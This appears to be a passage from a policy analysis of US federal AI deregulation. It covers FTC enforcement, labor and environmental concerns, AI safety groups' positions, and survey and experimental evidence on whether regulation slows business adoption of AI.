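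The FTC had also called the service unfair. To prove that, it had to show that the service caused or was likely to cause substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the benefits. The commissioners found no adequate allegation of harm and no evidence that the tool had little legitimate use. They reasoned that an order without a legal violation protects nobody and so unduly burdens innovation.

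Critics can reply that a tool for producing convincing reviews in bulk makes fraud much cheaper, and that a regulator should not have to wait for fake reviews to appear. But the FTC's reasoning is narrower than EPIC feared. It does not justify dropping an order against a company that broke the law, and the commissioners said they would continue to pursue companies that use AI to deceive or that lie about what their AI can do. The Action Plan may not have been decisive, since Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC chairman, dissented from the case in 2024 on much the same grounds.

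The FTC has also opened new cases. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. A subpoena does not establish wrongdoing, but it suggests the FTC is still policing AI companies. The commission appears more reluctant than before to restrict a tool because of what its users might do, but still willing to investigate the largest developers.

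### Workers

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions with nearly 15 million members, published its "Workers First Initiative on AI" in October 2025. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* reports that the federation called for openness about the data employers collect, human review of automated decisions and a ban on using AI surveillance to punish workers or fight unions. The federation also sought retraining, protection for creative workers' voices and likenesses, and disclosure of how the government uses AI. Its president, Liz Shuler, rejected what she called a "false choice" between competitiveness and workers' rights.

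Many of these demands would require new rules, but unions also want to keep what the Biden administration began. Its Labor Department published principles for employers and developers, a guide to AI and equal opportunity for federal contractors, and guidance on how labor standards apply to automated systems. The National Labor Relations Board's guidance covered surveillance that could interfere with organizing. The left-leaning Economic Policy Institute's *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence* reports that the Trump administration removed relevant documents from public websites and rolled back many of the protections, but it does not specify which protections. An employer that tracks hours with software must still pay the minimum wage, but workers may find it harder to learn how the law applies to them.

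Employers can argue that new rules would be premature because, as Axios noted, Yale Budget Lab researchers found no clear disruption of the labor market in the nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. By April 2026 the evidence was more mixed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) cites a finding by Revelio Labs, a labor market analytics company, that industries more exposed to AI had outsized losses of entry-level jobs. Job totals are also not a good test of rules on surveillance or automated firing, since those harms can occur while employment is rising.

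Unions have turned to collective bargaining in the meantime. A Las Vegas union of casino and hotel workers, for example, won advance notice of new technology. But only about 10% of American workers belong to a union, as Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, pointed out.

Union leaders also criticized Trump's March 2026 legislative framework for seeking to override state AI laws and speed up permits for data centers. However, electricians, pipefitters and others in the building trades have an obvious reason to want the construction that faster permits would allow.

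### Data centers and environmental law

On July 23, 2025, along with the Action Plan, Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for large data centers and the power equipment that serves them. It mainly covered projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity. The order covered several environmental laws, including these three:

- The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. Trump told agencies to make more use of categorical exclusions, which let them skip the detailed study for kinds of action that normally have no significant effect.
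- The Clean Air Act requires permits for major new sources of pollution, which can include gas turbines at a data center. Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise its regulations where that would speed up permits.
- The Clean Water Act requires a permit to fill wetlands and many other waters. Trump told the Army to consider a nationwide permit for data centers, which would approve qualifying projects on standard conditions instead of reviewing each one in full.

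Iyer (2025), in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, summarized the plan as "exempting those projects from federal environmental law", which is too broad. A data center excluded from environmental review must still meet pollution limits, and a nationwide water permit still sets conditions. The main loss to local residents is that they may learn less about a project before the government approves it and have fewer chances to object.

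Environmental groups consider that loss serious. KD Chavez of the Climate Justice Alliance said that the plan "opens the floodgates" to technology and oil companies and undermines communities' right to protect themselves. Public Citizen, which blames data centers for higher household electricity bills, wants developers to assess their effects on the power grid, consult residents and pay a fair share of the costs. Federal environmental review can reveal such costs, but state regulators set most retail electricity rates, so keeping the review would not by itself protect customers from higher bills.

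The business case is that delay does more harm than a shorter review would. Richards wrote that a data center, its power lines and its fiber connections can need permits from local, state and federal authorities, and that waiting for them raises costs and slows the growth of AI. He supported the nationwide water permit and the Federal Communications Commission's proposals to set page and time limits on its reviews. He noted that the National Environmental Policy Act only prescribes a procedure and cannot itself block a project. Environmental groups could use this to argue that the law is a modest burden. Richards did not estimate how much of the delay comes from federal rules. Many data centers stand on private land and need few federal approvals, so faster federal permits may save them little time.

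### AI safety organizations

Some AI safety groups, which worry most about the risks from very capable models, liked much of the Action Plan. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Iyer's outlet, Tech Policy Press, that the plan was about "increasing oversight of AI systems" without firm regulation. He welcomed its measures on biological security, model testing, incident response and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He was most concerned that the plan put pressure on states that had passed AI safeguards, which he considered essential to public trust. CDT, which works more on civil liberties, also praised the plan's support for model testing and security but called the plan "highly unbalanced" because it did little to prevent harm to people.

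Both found that the plan lacked obligations for developers. Better tests can show that a model is dangerous, but they do not by themselves oblige its developer to fix it or hold it back. A supporter of the plan could answer that the government has to learn to measure these risks before it can write sensible rules, and that a premature rule could make companies run the wrong tests.

Some people concerned about safety would combine lighter rules for ordinary uses with stricter ones for the most advanced models. A faulty scheduling tool does limited harm, and its users can usually correct the mistake, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could cause irreversible harm before a regulator can react. Ordinary uses also tend to have a regulator already, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical software, while no agency was set up to license general-purpose models. Anthropic's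 requests in March 2025 broadly followed this approach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also told TIME that the government should oversee models above a certain power and outside organizations should audit them.

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, and its co-signers want independent audits wherever AI helps decide who gets a home, a loan or a job, however simple the model. A basic tenant-screening program could wrongly turn away thousands of renters, even though it could not help anyone build a weapon. If the government regulated only the most capable models, the new rules would not cover that program, and renters would depend on older laws that the rollback might weaken.

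## Do federal rules slow AI adoption?

Federal rules clearly delay some uses of AI, such as self-driving cars without a steering wheel. It is much less clear that they explain why most American businesses do not use AI, because most businesses with no plans for AI say it does not apply to their work. There is also little direct evidence for the opposing claim that rules speed up adoption by building trust.

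### How many businesses use AI

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the bureau's results, reports that 24.6% said they had in the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% the previous November. The bureau then began calling AI "Super Intelligence" in its questions because of an executive order, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). The share was 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1, so the new name does not seem to have confused many businesses.

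Other estimates are much higher, mainly because they count workers or give more weight to large employers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the Census survey for November 2025 to January 2026 to estimate that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% if each firm counts in proportion to its number of employees.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), from the Federal Reserve, gives the figures that explain most of the difference. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ only 27% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%. If all of these large employers adopted AI, the share of firms using it would rise by less than one percentage point, but the share of people working at such firms could rise by tens of points.

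Allen also compared the Census figures with one survey of workers and another of executives. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) estimates how many businesses pay for AI.

| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that recently used AI | September 21 to October 4, 2026 | 24.6% |
| Businesses that recently used AI, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
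| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| Businesses that pay for an AI product or service | September 2026 | More than half |

Allen considered the Census survey the best source for the share of businesses that use AI, and the executives' figure a good upper limit on how many workers have access to it. Executives may feel pressure to report that their company uses AI, while businesses answering the Census Bureau may leave out minor uses.

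Finance and health care are heavily regulated, yet businesses in both use AI more than the average business. In early May 2026, 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with 19.8% of all businesses and about 14% of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. Health care and social assistance, at 27.6% in early October, was also above the national average. Regulation has not kept AI out of either industry, but it may keep AI out of particular tasks within them. A bank that writes advertisements with a chatbot counts as a user even if it has abandoned an AI model for approving loans. Among firms that use AI, 52% use it for sales and marketing, and 57% use it in three business functions or fewer.

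### What businesses without AI say

The Census Bureau also asked businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months why they had none, and let them choose more than one reason. According to *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), the most common answer nationally was that AI did not apply to their operations. About 20% had safety concerns, and a similar share did not know enough about what AI can do.

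The results for North Carolina, which closely match the national ones on overall use, are more detailed. Smith, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, reported these shares among businesses with no plans to use AI:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| AI is not applicable to the business | 63% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | About 22% |
| Privacy or security concerns | About 22% |
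| Cost | About 7% |
| Lack of skilled workers | About 6% |

The bureau's list of possible answers included laws and regulations, but neither Garcia Luna nor Smith mentions them among the main reasons. Both would likely have mentioned a very common answer, so law is probably not what stops most of these businesses. A landscaping company that sees no use for AI would gain little from a change to bank guidance or medical device rules.

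Owners who consider AI "not applicable" to their business may change their minds, however. Some may not have heard of a tool that would help them, and others may have tried one that was not good enough. Businesses told the bureau to expect a national rate of about 22% by the fall of 2026, but the actual rate was higher. Adoption grew without the broad rollback that business groups had requested. This suggests that better products and greater familiarity can raise adoption substantially under existing law, but it does not show how much faster adoption would have grown under lighter rules.

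### What the surveys can miss

The bureau asked for reasons only from businesses that did not plan to use AI, which made up about 56% of the national total, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Another 22% were unsure, and the rest expected to use AI. The bureau therefore would not have asked a hospital that uses AI to write up patient visits, but avoids diagnostic software because of the law, for its reasons. Large companies in regulated industries are the most likely to be in this position, since they are among the most likely to use some AI already.

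Rules can also keep a product off the market. If nobody sells driverless trucks, the owner of a trucking company might reasonably answer that AI is "not applicable" to the business. Fewer than 10% of transportation businesses in the Census supplement reported using AI. Some of the others may be waiting for products that federal rules have delayed, although many probably have little office work to automate.

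Privacy concerns are hard to classify as well. A clinic may keep patients' records out of a chatbot because it fears a leak, because it fears breaking medical privacy law, or both. Repealing the law would remove the legal risk but not the risk of a leak, which might grow. Clear guidance on which tools a clinic may use could address both concerns.

Counting businesses also doesn't measure the value of what they do with AI. Suppose 1,000 small shops use AI to write social media posts, and one company is waiting for approval of a tool that detects strokes. The shops have a far greater effect on the adoption rate, but the stroke tool could matter more to the public. Supporters of a rollback are mostly concerned with products like the stroke tool, so they could be right even if few businesses cite regulation. But they need evidence about each product, including what would go wrong if it reached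 the market without the rule.

Only about 10% of the businesses that the bureau contacted for the supplement responded. That was still around 117,000 businesses, so chance errors in the national figures are small. But the results could be misleading if businesses with legal worries were more or less likely than others to respond.

### An experiment on managers

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, tested the effect of regulation more directly. They recruited more than a thousand American managers in health care, transportation and retail, including related industries such as drug development and wholesale trade. Everyone read an introduction about the spread of AI. The researchers then randomly assigned managers to a control group or to read about one of four kinds of regulation:

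- A general AI law, based on the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required large companies to assess their own AI systems.
- The approach of the agency responsible for the manager's industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for health care.
- Existing law that already applies to AI, including the law on negligence, employment and civil rights.
- California's consumer privacy law, which was about to take effect.

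The control group read that businesses should think about privacy, safety, bias and transparency, but read nothing about regulation. This helped separate the effect of mentioning regulation from the effect of reminding managers that AI has risks. All the managers then answered questions about their plans for AI, including how many business processes they would use it in and how they would spend their AI budget.

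Managers who read about the general AI law planned to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes than the control group. Reading about industry-specific regulation had a smaller effect. Reading about the general law also raised the share of the AI budget for developing a strategy by 3 percentage points, mostly by reducing the shares for training employees and buying AI software.

The effects varied by industry and size. Regulation reduced planned adoption in health care and retail but not in transportation. This may be partly because the transportation managers who read about their own regulator learned that it wanted to remove unnecessary barriers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the transportation managers who read about the other three kinds of regulation saw the same text as managers in other industries.

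The reduction was greater in firms with less than $10 million in revenue, which fits the argument that compliance is most burdensome for small firms. But most of these firms would have been exempt from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have covered only companies with at least $50 million in annual receipts or personal information on more than a million consumers. Their managers may have been reacting to the idea of regulation rather than to duties they would have had, and clearer information might have reassured them.

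This is the best evidence that regulation can discourage adoption, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed in other ways. It is less relevant to the rollback. The managers reported their intentions just after reading a short text, and the researchers did not observe what they later bought. The largest reported effect was for a new law covering AI in general, whereas most rules that agencies might repeal are older and cover one industry. A company that has already paid to comply with an old rule may change little when the rule is repealed. The experiment also took place more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer managers had used AI themselves. Cuéllar, one of the researchers, and the same colleagues later published a version with a similar conclusion about intentions.

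### What happened when rules changed

Research on actual behavior gives some support to the managers' answers. Lee and colleagues concluded from earlier studies that government privacy rules have mostly slowed technology adoption. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, Miller and Tucker (2009) studied electronic medical records. States had passed laws at different times to restrict hospitals' disclosure of patient information, so Miller and Tucker could compare hospitals with and without such laws. They estimated that the laws reduced adoption by about a quarter. An electronic system is more useful if a hospital can exchange records with others, and the laws made this harder. The same could happen with AI tools that need data from many hospitals, but Miller and Tucker studied an older technology and state rather than federal laws.

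Driverless cars offer a more recent case. Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, makes vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. In August 2025, NHTSA exempted them from several design standards so that Zoox could demonstrate them on public roads. Zoox began offering free rides to the public in Las Vegas the following month, which suggests that the exemption mattered. General Motors had never received a decision on a similar request. But Waymo had already been running driverless taxis for years by installing its system in ordinary cars, which kept their steering wheels and so met the standards. In this case, the federal rules restricted the design of driverless taxis more than their use.

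The evidence from medical software is weaker. The FDA eased its guidance in January 2026, but health care's lead over the national rate of AI use narrowed from 2.9 percentage points between November 2025 and January 2026 to 1.8 points between July and October, by Kent Applied's calculation. A large increase in AI use from the change might have widened that lead. The change may still have had some effect, because the sector includes child care and other social assistance, much of its AI use probably never required FDA approval, and hospitals can take more than a few months to buy new software.

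Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) summarizes a survey that asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Reported use was highest in the United States, at 78%, as supporters of light regulation would expect, but lowest, at 59%, in Australia, which has no general AI law. Germany, where the European Union's AI Act had begun to apply, ranked above Australia. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI, while older firms and those with older directors were less likely to. Such differences could easily outweigh the effect of regulation.

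### Do rules build trust and speed up adoption?

Consumer and civil-rights groups often argue that people will not use AI unless the law protects them, and OSTP also linked public trust to faster adoption. A rule can speed adoption this way only if distrust is keeping people from using AI, the rule reduces that distrust, and the added use exceeds the use lost because of the rule's costs.

Polls show strong support for AI rules. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technology and national security, reports on a survey of 3,128 adults from April and May 2025. In it, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules. Keeping the rules had the support of 88% of Democrats and 79% of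 Republicans.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). More people worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI (58%) than that it would go too far (21%).

These results are a political problem for anyone who wants to remove safety rules for the sake of speed. They are weaker evidence about particular regulations, because the Gallup question described the rules only by their purposes, safety and data security, which few people oppose. Someone who chose to keep those rules could also want driverless trucks to use flashing beacons instead of roadside warning devices. Neither poll shows that respondents would use AI more if the government regulated it more strictly.

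People also use AI they do not trust. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) presents a Census Bureau survey from June 2025 in which 35% of adults said someone in their household used AI to search for information. Only 14% trusted the information it gave them. Someone looking for a recipe can tolerate an unreliable answer because it is easy to check and a mistake does little harm.

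Trust should matter more when mistakes are serious or hard to detect. A patient cannot easily check a diagnosis, and a small hospital may lack the staff to test the software that produced it, so both might rely on a regulator's approval. Patients may also avoid medical AI if they do not know who will see their records. *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a survey in which Americans said they were increasingly concerned about their health data. Stronger privacy protection could plausibly increase the use of medical AI, although people do not always act on the concerns they express in surveys.

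The experiment with managers suggests that the burdens of regulation can outweigh the benefits of trust, at least in a company's early plans. Reading about regulation led managers to consider safety more important but to plan to use AI in fewer processes. The experiment could not measure whether customers would have become more willing to use the companies' products.

Research on the sharing of medical records offers better evidence for the trust argument. *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016) examined state laws on health information exchanges, the networks through which hospitals and doctors share patient data. Privacy rules on their own tended to reduce the number of exchanges. But among states that offered incentives to create exchanges, only those that also required patients' consent had a net increase in operating exchanges.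 Exchanges in those states also reported less concern about privacy.

Miller and Tucker found that privacy laws slowed a related technology. Together, the two studies suggest that a privacy law's effect depends on how it is written and what accompanies it. A restriction on sharing data makes a network less useful. A consent requirement adds work, but it may reassure patients enough to be worthwhile if the state helps pay for the system. Neither study tested AI, and a health information exchange depends more on patients' cooperation than a bank's fraud detection software does on customers' cooperation. The trust argument is therefore more convincing for AI products that people can refuse to use than for those that a company can adopt without asking them.
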